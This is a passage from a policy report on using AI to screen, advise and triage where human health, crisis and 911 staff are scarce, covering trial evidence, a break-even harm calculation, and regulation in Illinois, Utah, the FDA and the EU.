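A later trial tested whether the system led more people to get checked. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. Half had the AI examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The rest were referred to an eye doctor and given information about why the examination mattered. Within six months, all of the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the others. The AI group's rate was higher because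 patients could be examined at a clinic they were already visiting. The researchers did not measure whether the screening prevented sight loss.

Completion rates can be much lower outside a trial. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses in Thailand use a Google system. The system rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade, often because the room was not dark enough, and those patients might have to travel to another clinic.

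Screening also depends on having someone to treat the people it finds. In Rwanda, Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues (2022) randomised 275 patients who needed a referral to get their result from an AI at once or from a human grader some days later. Of those who got the immediate result, 51.5% went to the eye clinic, compared with 39.6% of the others, but that still left almost half who did not go.

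### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have X-ray machines but few radiologists. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended allowing computer programs to replace human readers when screening people aged 15 or over. The program gives each X-ray a score. Anyone who scores above a chosen threshold has their sputum tested for the bacterium in a laboratory, and the diagnosis is based on that test.

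*Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared five AI programs with three radiologists on X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five programs did better than the radiologists. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cases, the two best cleared 74% and 73% of people without the disease. Any of the five could have halved the number of laboratory tests while finding at least 90% of cases. The programs were less accurate for older people and for those who had had tuberculosis before, whose lungs may carry old scars.

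*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough in Malawi* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomised 1,462 adults at a clinic. Among those who started tuberculosis treatment, the median wait was 11 days with usual care and one day when the clinic offered HIV testing and a computer-read X-ray. HIV testing alone reduced the wait to six days, so the X-ray accounts for only part of the gain. Few participants had tuberculosis, so these figures are based on a small number of people.

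### Advice in clinics short of clinicians

In most trials of language models in poorer health systems, the models have advised health workers, who stayed in charge. The largest early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 primary care clinics run by the company Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool based on an OpenAI model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Others worked without it.

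Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes, with 3.8% and 4.3% saying they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI helped run the study.

Every patient in the study, including those in the control group, had a consultation with a trained clinician, so the AI replaced nobody. The study is good evidence that AI can improve a staffed clinic, but it cannot show what the same model would do for a village without staff. There the model would have to gather the facts itself from patients who might not know which symptoms matter, and no clinician would be present to disregard a bad suggestion.

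### Why screening has stronger evidence than conversation

Screening software is used to answer one question about one kind of image, and a specialist or laboratory can establish the right answer. Researchers can therefore count its errors in a few hundred or a few thousand patients. A therapy chatbot may receive any message, and experts can disagree about the best reply. Its trials mostly measure how participants say they feel, and participants know whether they were given the chatbot.

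A confirmatory laboratory test also limits the harm when the X-ray program wrongly flags a healthy person, because it will usually correct the error. If the program wrongly clears someone with tuberculosis, no test follows, so clinics set the threshold to catch most cases and accept many false alarms. A chatbot's user can act on a bad reply straight away, and often nobody else sees it.

The comparison with no service is also fairer for screening than for services built on conversation. Where no one is available to read X-rays, they would otherwise go unread or the patient would go untested, and a person who gets a negative result can still see a nurse. Conversation can itself be the treatment, so replacing a human conversation with AI takes away more. Where a service does both, such as a helpline that listens to callers and refers them to clinics, the evidence for narrow tools supports automating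 at most the referral.

### Results from older systems

Most of these trials tested AI that is much weaker than today's. The London trial used a 2022–23 version of Wysa, which relied on a predetermined library of content. Most tools Huang and colleagues reviewed were online courses. Kuta and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Clark's chatbots date from 2025. Poor results from these systems may not hold for a current model, which would probably understand the girl's remark about eternity more often. Clark's conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so a service could repeat his test on its own chatbot in a few days.

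Good results may not carry over either. Therabot's safety record comes from one model with staff reading its replies, and it may not apply to a newer model without that review. People may also keep using a model longer if they find it easier to talk to. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students used the chatbot about twice as much as the least lonely and improved more, but the students had it for only 12 weeks, so the trial can't show how years of use would affect their other relationships.

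How well eye and X-ray software works depends less on progress in language models than on the camera, the patients and the threshold. A new version of an X-ray program can give the same image a different score, so a clinic that upgrades has to reset its threshold using local patients with known sputum results.

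## Setting safety requirements when the alternative is nothing

Regulators usually base the requirements for a service on what trained staff do. A therapist needs a licence, and a benefits officer must apply the rules correctly. When AI replaces staff who have gone, some people would keep the human standard, and others would lower it to match what users would have without the AI. A compromise is to fix a few minimum requirements and let the performance targets vary for a limited time.

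### Keeping the human standard

Illinois has put a version of this position into law. *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI to book appointments, process bills and keep notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent treatment decisions or detect emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

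The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. The state also wanted to protect the jobs of its behavioural health workers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). A rule that makes replacement illegal also gives employers a reason to keep the human service open, though critics can call protecting those jobs protectionism.

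Just and Elvevåg (2026), in *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care*, answer the argument that AI is better than nothing by asking whom it excludes. Developers mostly design such tools in English and other major languages, for people with digital skills. People with the least access to human care may therefore get a substitute that wasn't designed for them and that hides the gap in services. Just and Elvevåg want patients to have a right to human care, especially where they may feel powerless or humiliated.

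Tavory (2024), in *Regulating AI in Mental Health*, proposes giving developers of therapy chatbots duties similar to a therapist's. In Tavory's example, a support bot messaged a user that it would now be available only to paying customers. Professional obligations limit how a therapist can leave a patient, but the bot's developers had no such obligations. An AI that replaces a withdrawn service can also be withdrawn, which may leave its users with nothing again.

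Another reason to keep the standard is that lowering it whenever staff leave would give organisations an incentive to close their human services, since the replacements would face easier rules.

The weakness of this position is that a ban does not supply a therapist. *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that only 33% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in low-income countries, get care from mental health professionals. Someone in Illinois who can't find a therapist can still open ChatGPT. The Act exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, but its text leaves unclear whether a general chatbot qualifies. The ban may therefore most restrict products that openly offer therapy, including those backed by trials.

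The Act also exempts peer support, which it defines as support from people who have had a mental health condition or an addiction. This exemption would probably have covered many of the eating-disorder helpline's volunteers, but it could not cover a chatbot that replaced them.

### Lowering the standard to match the fallback

If someone would otherwise get nothing, a rule that blocks a helpful but imperfect AI leaves them worse off. Luis Wenus runs Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments in Utah. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), he argues that AI will matter most where people "otherwise would not receive" care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. Still, Nolla accepted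 physician review, and the Chamber supports requirements that rise with risk.

Human staff may also fall short of the standard set for them, as the auditors found when they made test calls to Canada's tax agents. If a chatbot had to be right 95% of the time before it could take general tax questions, callers would avoid the chatbot's errors but still face the agents' errors.

Requiring an AI service only to match the fallback sets no fixed minimum for safety. The worse the fallback, the more harm the AI may do. This standard also doesn't take into account who bears the harm.

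### Fixed minimums and variable targets

The compromise separates minimum requirements from performance targets. A minimum requirement, such as passing a suicidal caller to a person, applies no matter how bad the fallback is. A performance target, such as the share of questions answered correctly, can be lower when the fallback is worse. The lower target expires on a set date so that an emergency arrangement doesn't become the normal service by default. Utah's AI office largely works this way, though it bases its requirements on the risk of the task rather than on how bad the fallback is.

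Herbener and colleagues describe stepped care, in which patients start with the least intensive treatment and move up if it fails. A chatbot could be one of the lower steps. But they warn that replacing practitioners, even partly, could undermine patients' rights and safety. Stepped care depends on more intensive treatment being available, and an organisation that has dismissed its staff may no longer be able to offer it.

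Meeting minimum safety requirements costs money, so a charity with little funding might respond by offering no service at all. That is a good reason to keep the list short and to choose requirements that prevent a lot of harm for their cost.

### The break-even harm rate

A simple calculation shows how much harm an AI can do before it becomes worse than no service. Let *b* be the share of users it helps, *h* the share it harms, and *w* the number of people helped that one harm outweighs. The AI's net benefit per user is *b* − *w* × *h*, which is positive only if

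*h* < *b* / *w*

In the earlier example of a helpline with 10,000 callers a year, the AI helped 8% of callers and harmed 1%, or 100 people. If harming one person counts as much as helping 20, the AI can harm at most 0.4% of callers (8% / 20), or 40 people, before it does more harm than good. At that weighting, the AI would be worse than no service. It would be better only if harming one person counted for less than helping eight.

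When people have some other service, the AI must beat that instead. If the fallback helps a share *b*₀ and harms a share *h*₀, the condition becomes

*h* < *h*₀ + (*b* − *b*₀) / *w*

The full human line in the example helped 10.8% of all callers and harmed about 0.108%. With *w* at 20, the limit on the AI's harm rate is 0.108% + (8% − 10.8%) / 20 = −0.032%. A harm rate cannot be negative, so even a harmless AI would be worse than the human line.

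| Fallback | Share it helps | Highest harm rate at which the AI is better | Harm-free cases needed to support that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.40% | about 750 |
| Human line, half size | 5.4% | 0.18% | about 1,630 |
| Human line, full size | 10.8% | None | Not applicable |

This result depends on *w*. If one harm outweighed more than about 26 people helped, a harmless AI would do better than the human line because of the human line's own 11 harms. Even then the limit would be very strict, at about 0.05% for a weight of 50.

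The last column uses the rule of three, the 3/*n* limit already applied to the chatbot trials. If the true rate of harm were 0.4%, the chance of seeing no harm in 750 cases would be about 5%. An agency that sees none in that many cases can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.4%. If one person is harmed, the agency needs about 1,190 cases to support the same limit.

A rule that requires 750 clean cases would also reject some good systems. An AI with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a quarter of the limit, would have a 47% chance of passing. The agency should plan for a longer test and decide beforehand how many harms it will accept at each length. It must contact the 750 people or check their records, since it cannot rely on complaints. If the supplier changes the model during the test, the agency should restart the count.

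Managers can easily overstate *b* because some people would improve without help, as some on the waiting list in the Therabot trial did. If half of the 8% would have solved their problem anyway, the real benefit is 4%, the limit falls to 0.2%, and the agency needs about 1,500 harm-free cases.

Choosing *w* is a moral judgement, and the organisation should publish its choice before seeing the results. For a late-filing fine, *w* might be 3, which gives a limit of 2.7%. For a death, it might be 1,000 or far more. At 1,000, the limit is 0.008%. Supporting that limit would take 37,500 harm-free cases, and the largest chatbot trial discussed earlier had fewer than 1,000 participants.

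This is the best argument for fixed minimums. Suppose one harm in 100 is a catastrophe with a weight of 1,000 and the other 99 have a weight of 10. The average weight is then about 20, and catastrophes account for half of it. If an organisation prevents the catastrophes by handing those callers to a person, it halves the total weighted harm, and the limit for the remaining harms doubles to 0.8%.

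### How law has handled scarcity before

US law already lets doctors use less well-proven treatments when patients have no good alternative. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, oversees three of the four arrangements in the table. States control the fourth, crisis standards of care, which are the rules hospitals follow when a disaster leaves them without enough staff or equipment for normal treatment.

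| Arrangement | What it relaxes | What it keeps | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian device exemption, for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the US | Proof that the device is effective | Evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk and that its probable benefit outweighs its risk; approval by a local committee; a label admitting that effectiveness is unproven | No fixed date, but the FDA can withdraw it if the conditions no longer hold |
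| Emergency use authorisation | Full approval, since evidence that a product "may be effective" is enough | Benefits that outweigh risks; information for patients, including any option to refuse; reports of harm | When the government ends its emergency declaration or the FDA revokes the authorisation |
| Expanded access to unapproved drugs | The need for approval, or for a place in a trial | Informed consent; ethics review; reports of harm | At the end of the treatment the FDA allowed, or when the drug wins approval |
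| Crisis standards of care | Normal staffing, space and equipment, and sometimes the usual access to scarce treatment | The duty to care for patients; fair and public rules; discrimination law | When the state lifts them |

Expanded access includes a test similar to the break-even calculation. Before giving one patient an unapproved drug, a doctor must judge that its probable risk is no greater than that of the disease. Expanded access also must not interfere with trials that could lead to the drug's approval. For a public service, the equivalent would be to keep the data and spare staff needed to find out whether the AI works.

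Governments can end emergency measures quickly. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in some hospital patients with COVID-19 in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation in June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. Idaho extended crisis standards of care to the whole state in September 2021 and lifted them in most of the state that November.

In all of these arrangements, the organisation that wants looser requirements cannot declare the shortage by itself. The health secretary declares that an emergency justifies using unapproved products, and the FDA decides whether a comparable device already exists. But a benefits agency that replaces its phone line with AI usually judges for itself that it has no alternative. An auditor or regulator could make that judgement instead, using costings and records of demand.

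The analogy with crisis standards weakens over time. Those standards are designed for disasters that pass, after which staff return, whereas a helpline that closes for lack of money has no natural date for reopening. An organisation that adopts the relaxed standard therefore also has to set a deadline for ending it.

### Utah's staged pilots

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates a field can agree to set aside a particular state rule for a particular AI product. According to the office's *Authorized AI Pilots*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. Companies remain subject to all other laws.

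Nolla's agreement runs from October 2026 to October 2027. The app assesses photos of an adult's face and can prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. In the first stage, with 100 patients, two physicians review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second stage, with 500 patients, physicians review the prescriptions afterwards. After that, they check only samples of the prescriptions.

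ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe weekly reviews followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. To advance, the system must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that should halt a prescription. If a serious harm occurs, physicians go back to reviewing every case. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time, and the company may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm.

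By the rule of three, if no hard stop is missed in 100 patients, the miss rate is probably below 3%, and if none is missed in 600, it is probably below 0.5%. Samples of this size are reasonable for acne cream, where most mistakes are easy to reverse, but would be far too small for a crisis line. The office is also less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has kept emergency care and unstable patients out of its pilots.

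The pilot by Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions, caused more controversy. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged its suspension, partly because the AI would eventually authorise refills by itself. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That answered the concern about the current phase but not about later ones. A 2026 amendment then required 250 prescriptions in each group of medications, instead of 250 in total, before the pilot could move to the next phase. It also removed two drugs from the list. In October 2026, a year after signing, the pilot was still in its first phase.

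Legion Health's pilot for psychiatric refills, which has not started, has stricter thresholds. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A physician can overlook the same problem as the AI, so high agreement doesn't prove the AI is safe. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a JAMA Health Forum analysis of the Doctronic pilot that found meaningful safeguards but limited evidence from before the launch, and called for independent evaluation.

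The Utah pilot closest to a withdrawn service involved dental care. Dentacor sent hygienists to shelters and recovery programmes, where a supervising dentist is rarely present. For three conditions, the state allowed a hygienist to go ahead without a dentist if an AI reading of the X-ray matched the hygienist's conclusion. If it didn't, the case went to a dentist. Patients signed a consent form stating plainly that no dentist was supervising. The state relaxed one professional rule for a few narrow tasks, and the agreement expired in May 2026.

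Under Utah's newer agreements with two health systems, a complete request to move a pilot to its next phase counts as approved if the office does not answer within 30 business days. If the office itself loses staff, pilots could advance to lighter supervision because nobody had time to read the reports. Treating silence as refusal would be safer.

### The position in Washington and Brussels

A state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission. Utah's office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

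The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app company's website, reports that the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices included no generative product for a mental health condition on 29 September 2026. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to assess generative AI devices before and after they reach the market. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of comments. The Chamber's response describes a proposal to rate devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. A chatbot that replaces a crisis worker would rate high on both.

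The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets some companies offer digital devices that the agency has not authorised. The devices are for people with certain chronic diseases whose care a new Medicare payment model is expected to cover. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) explains that the agency intends not to enforce requirements such as authorisation before marketing. One of the first four companies, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that gives cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Another, SonderMind, has an app that is meant for use alongside treatment and is unsuitable for people who are suicidal or psychotic, MedTech Dive reports.

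In return, companies must collect data on patients, share it with the FDA and later apply for authorisation, according to *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. The firm lists informed consent among the requirements that companies can ask the FDA not to enforce. Expanded access, the older scheme, requires informed consent even for dying patients, so TEMPO is looser on that point.

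The European Union's AI Act instead sets duties by type of use. Tavory lists human supervision, transparency and fairness among the requirements for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices, as well as systems that public bodies use to decide who gets essential benefits or to sort emergency calls. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A European agency that replaces benefits staff with AI this winter will do so before the Act's main safeguards apply.

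The delay gives every developer more time, even when people already have the service its system would provide. A government could still require its own agencies to meet the high-risk duties early, as a condition of funding.

### Which requirements should stay fixed

Four requirements should apply to any AI replacement, however bad the fallback is.

The organisation must have a working way to transfer a caller in crisis to a human. Many helplines can arrange this cheaply through an existing crisis service, such as the US 988 line. If 2% of the 10,000 callers were in crisis, there would be 200 handovers a year, or about four a week. The organisation should test whether indirect remarks also trigger the handover, like the one some chatbots missed in Clark's test.

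The hard case is a crisis line that closes where no other exists. A suicidal person might be better off talking to an AI than to nobody, and this requirement would prevent an organisation from offering the AI alone. But rare, fatal mistakes matter most on such a line, and no trial has shown that an unsupervised chatbot avoids them. A public body that closes a crisis line is also better able than its callers to pay for a few people on call.

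Disclosure costs almost nothing. Users should know that they are dealing with a machine, whether anyone checks its answers, and where they can still reach a person. Dentacor's consent form is an example of blunt disclosure. Disclosure won't prevent bad answers, but without it people cannot choose to go elsewhere, and the better-than-nothing argument assumes they have that choice.

The requirements to keep conversations, follow up a sample of users and report serious harms must also stay. An organisation that does not do all three cannot know *b* or *h*, so it cannot show that its AI is better than nothing. Keeping records creates a privacy risk, especially on a helpline, so the organisation should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

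Budget cuts should not reduce legal entitlements. Someone who qualifies for a benefit still qualifies when the office has no staff, and they should not lose their claim date because an AI gave them a wrong answer. Any legal duty to have a person review a decision continues to apply. So does disability and discrimination law, which partly answers Just and Elvevåg's worry about the people whom digital tools exclude.

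The right to compensation is the most contested of these. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US law protected makers of emergency vaccines and treatments from most lawsuits, but the government set up a compensation fund for people with serious injuries. Utah left patients' right to sue intact and required companies to self-insure or buy insurance. Utah's approach is better when AI replaces a human service, because the organisation that saves money on staff should pay for the AI's mistakes. If a charity can't afford insurance, its funder could cover the cost.

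### Which requirements can vary

The accuracy target can be lower when the fallback is worse, provided the harm rate stays below the break-even limit. The range of questions, opening hours and waiting time can vary too. For tasks where mistakes are minor and reversible, staff can move from checking every answer beforehand to checking samples, as in Utah. A regulator can suspend a licensing rule for a narrow task, as Utah did for dental hygienists, if another check takes its place.

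These concessions should last no more than a year at a time. An organisation may be unable to offer anything but the AI in the month a phone line closes, but after a year it has had time to find money, recruit volunteers or join another service. At the first renewal, it should compare the AI with the human service it could have rebuilt by then. In the 10,000-person example, if it could have rebuilt a line half the original size, the limit on harm falls from 0.4% to 0.18%.

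## Sorting callers and patients for the remaining staff

An organisation that still has some staff can use AI to decide whom they deal with first. This triage rations a human service instead of ending it. It can also meet the minimum requirement of passing a caller in crisis to a person, if the tool recognises the crisis.

### How triage works

People tell the system what they need by phone, text or online form. It then estimates how urgent each case is, using fixed questions, a predictive score or a language model. Based on that estimate, it directs each person to a destination such as a dispatcher, a nurse or a web page. When it transfers someone to a member of staff, it also passes on the details collected so far. Everyone else gets a later appointment, an automated answer or nothing, and few organisations keep good records of what happens to them.

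Under-triage means rating an urgent case as not urgent. Over-triage is the opposite error. Each unnecessary referral takes time from the same few staff, so over-triage can delay help for the people who need it most, even though it looks safer. Unlike X-ray screening for tuberculosis, a phone service has no laboratory test to correct its false alarms.

### Voice agents in understaffed 911 centres

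Los Angeles had 92 vacancies for call centre operators in October 2025, according to a police report in the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026). The police estimated that they would need 100 emergency operators a day to meet the standard of answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. On three sampled days in August 2025, they had between 28 and 34 operators assigned solely to 911 and answered 44% to 65% of calls in time.

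Hiring more operators helps, but slowly, because training takes about a year. On 4 August 2025 Los Angeles had ten more 911 operators than on the same date a year earlier, and the share of calls answered in time had risen from 45% to 65%. But the police lost 75 operators in the first eight months of 2025 and hired only 56 in the first ten.

Many calls to these centres are about noise, parking or lost property. The centre in Volusia County, Florida, gets about 1,000 non-emergency calls and 800 to 1,000 emergency calls a day (ClickOrlando, 2025). In Los Angeles, operators on the non-emergency line must answer any waiting 911 call first. A voice agent that takes non-emergency calls could free staff for emergencies and serve callers who might otherwise spend a long time on hold.

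Centres report very different results:

- In Grant County, Washington, the voice agent cut non-emergency calls to staff by about 75%. This is a vendor figure, from Aurelian's *MACC 911*.
- In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant processed up to 40% of calls on administrative lines by March 2025, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
- In Monterey County, California, AI resolved 2,920 of 9,635 calls (30%) without a call-taker in April 2024. The county's 911 director gave this figure in NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
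- In Lake County, Indiana, which has a "critical staffing shortage", a voice agent has taken more than 35,000 calls, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

None of these figures comes from an independent evaluation, and none shows how often an agent missed an emergency. Aurelian reports that its agent took about 15,000 calls in Grant County in two months and that 20% of the callers, about 3,000, spoke to a human for reasons such as domestic violence or a crime in progress. The calls also produced about 7,000 incident reports, which staff reviewed afterwards. Depending on how much those groups overlap, staff neither heard the caller nor read a report for between 5,000 and 8,000 calls. Most of these were probably trivial. To find the exceptions, the centre could listen to a sample and check how many of the callers rang 911 within the next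 day.

Los Angeles police were more cautious and asked for AI that transcribes and summarises calls for non-emergency operators but does not answer the phone. They wrote that they knew of no technology that other cities had used successfully to take non-emergency calls. In Snohomish County, Washington, an AI assistant tracks whether dispatchers have asked the necessary questions but never speaks to callers, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. The county also uses AI agents on its non-emergency line.

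Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or still evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

### New Orleans and the limits of a narrow rule

New Orleans lets an AI agent answer some emergency calls. A single car crash can bring 20 or more calls, the city's 911 director, Karl Fasold, told Audacy. The agent answers only when every dispatcher is busy and the caller is within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). It asks whether the call is about that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. OPCD, the agency that runs the 911 centre, adds in *No, New Orleans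 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* that callers who say yes can stay on the line if they were in the crash or know more about it.

This is a good design, because callers who give unclear answers reach a person, and they would otherwise be waiting. It still went wrong in a serious case on 1 January 2025, when a man drove a truck into crowds on Bourbon Street. The first two people who called 911 reached an AI agent, which then passed them to a human. The centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds, according to Government Technology (2026). A human might have made the same mistake from the first few words. But the agent should answer only when someone has already reported a crash nearby, so either another report was open or the agent was operating outside its rule. It isn't clear from public accounts which happened.

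### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle uses AI to help decide which 911 medical callers don't get an ambulance straight away. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, found that software from the Danish company Corti had been analysing these calls without callers' knowledge. Since December 2023 it has shown dispatchers a pop-up when it flags a call as suitable for a nurse line in Texas. Dispatchers make the final decision, and the fire department says it doesn't penalise those who ignore the prompts.

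The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, defended the tool as a response to a "rapidly rising call load" and a limited number of crews, according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026). His argument has some merit, since an ambulance sent to a minor problem is unavailable for a cardiac arrest. The nurse line can also offer a video consultation or clinic visit, which may suit some callers better.

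Seattle cannot show whether it is diverting the right callers, and the department told Beekman it had no metrics on callers' outcomes to share. The department's medical director credited the prompts with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line, which a spokesperson later corrected to 32%. The rise shows that the tool changed what dispatchers did, but some of the extra callers may have needed an ambulance. The prompts were also meant to make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but did not. Even so, the medical director told a 2025 symposium that the system had been validated and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls.

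Callers face the greatest risk after they are handed over to the nurse line. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, runs the line, and the usual ambulance response standards don't apply to callers sent there. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, a retiree, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher sent her to the nurse line. She never got care and was later found dead in her apartment. The contractor settled her estate's lawsuit in August 2026 on confidential terms, according to EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026).

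AI played no part in that decision, because the prompts began a year later, but they now send more people into the same arrangement. In September 2026 Scoggins acknowledged a gap in the department's tracking of diverted calls, and officials were considering whether to record ambulance waits, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026). Following up a few hundred diverted callers would cost far less than the about $260,000 a year the city pays for Corti, and would show how many ended up in hospital.

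### Triage in the English health service

NHS Talking Therapies, England's free programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression, lets people refer themselves. Some of its services use Limbic Access, a chatbot that asks about symptoms and risk and passes the answers to the clinician who will assess the patient. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared services that used it with similar services that did not, covering 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 6% in the services without the chatbot and by 15% in those with it, where they rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people, a much smaller group.

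The researchers did not assign the chatbot to services at random, and several of them worked for Limbic. The study is still good evidence that an easy form of intake brings in people who would not otherwise have asked for help. It did not test whether the chatbot got the most urgent patients seen sooner. If a service receives 15% more referrals with the same number of therapists, waits will get longer unless the chatbot saves the therapists enough time to compensate.

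General practice has a similar problem. Since October 2025 NHS England has required practices to accept online requests throughout the working day. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, objected that urgent requests could go unnoticed among routine ones. Software can sort the requests and book appointments. Rapid Health, a vendor, reports that the wait for a routine appointment fell from 11 days to three at one practice that used its triage tool. This before-and-after comparison does not measure how patients fared when the software rated them wrongly.

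### Evidence on missed emergencies

The Danish research behind Seattle's interest in Corti found that its software recognised cardiac arrest in calls faster than dispatchers did, though with more false alarms. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether dispatchers do better with alerts from such software, using a randomised trial of 169,049 Danish emergency calls. When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, they randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

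Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests with alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about one in eight suspected calls was a confirmed cardiac arrest. The trial involved trained dispatchers who already caught most cases, so it cannot show what the alerts would do in a centre full of new recruits.

General chatbots have done worse in tests without a dispatcher. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health product on written cases whose urgency doctors had already agreed on. The product underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, for example by advising an appointment within a day or two for a dangerous complication of diabetes. Newer models may do better. The cases were invented, and the researchers did not test human call handlers on them.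 An organisation planning to let a chatbot decide who reaches its staff can run the same kind of test on its own system before launch.

### Why staffing changes the best setting

Most triage tools, like the X-ray programs, flag cases that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the urgent cases but also causes more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how many people the staff can handle.

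Suppose a service gets 1,000 contacts, of which 50 are urgent, and has enough staff to handle 200. A sensitive setting flags 45 urgent cases and 285 non-urgent ones. Staff can handle only 200 of these 330, so if they take them in random order, they reach about 27 urgent cases (45 × 200 / 330). A stricter setting flags 40 urgent cases and 114 non-urgent ones. Staff can handle all 154, so they reach all 40 of the flagged urgent cases.

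The table shows how many urgent cases are reached at three staffing levels. It leaves out any spare time staff could give to people the tool did not flag.

| Contacts staff can deal with | No triage | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | about 14 | about 26 |
| 200 | 10 | about 27 | 40 |
| 400 | 20 | 45 | 40 |

The sensitive setting is better only when staff can handle nearly 300 contacts or more. A service that cut its capacity from 400 to 200 and kept that setting would reach 18 fewer urgent cases, and switching settings would avoid 13 of those losses. The tool's measured accuracy would not change. A manager who compared only the settings' under-triage rates, 10% and 20%, would wrongly keep the sensitive one.

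*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, an alert makes a person more likely to request a service, but some people request it without an alert. Staff have empty slots if the threshold for sending alerts is too strict, and less urgent requests crowd out more urgent ones if it is too loose.

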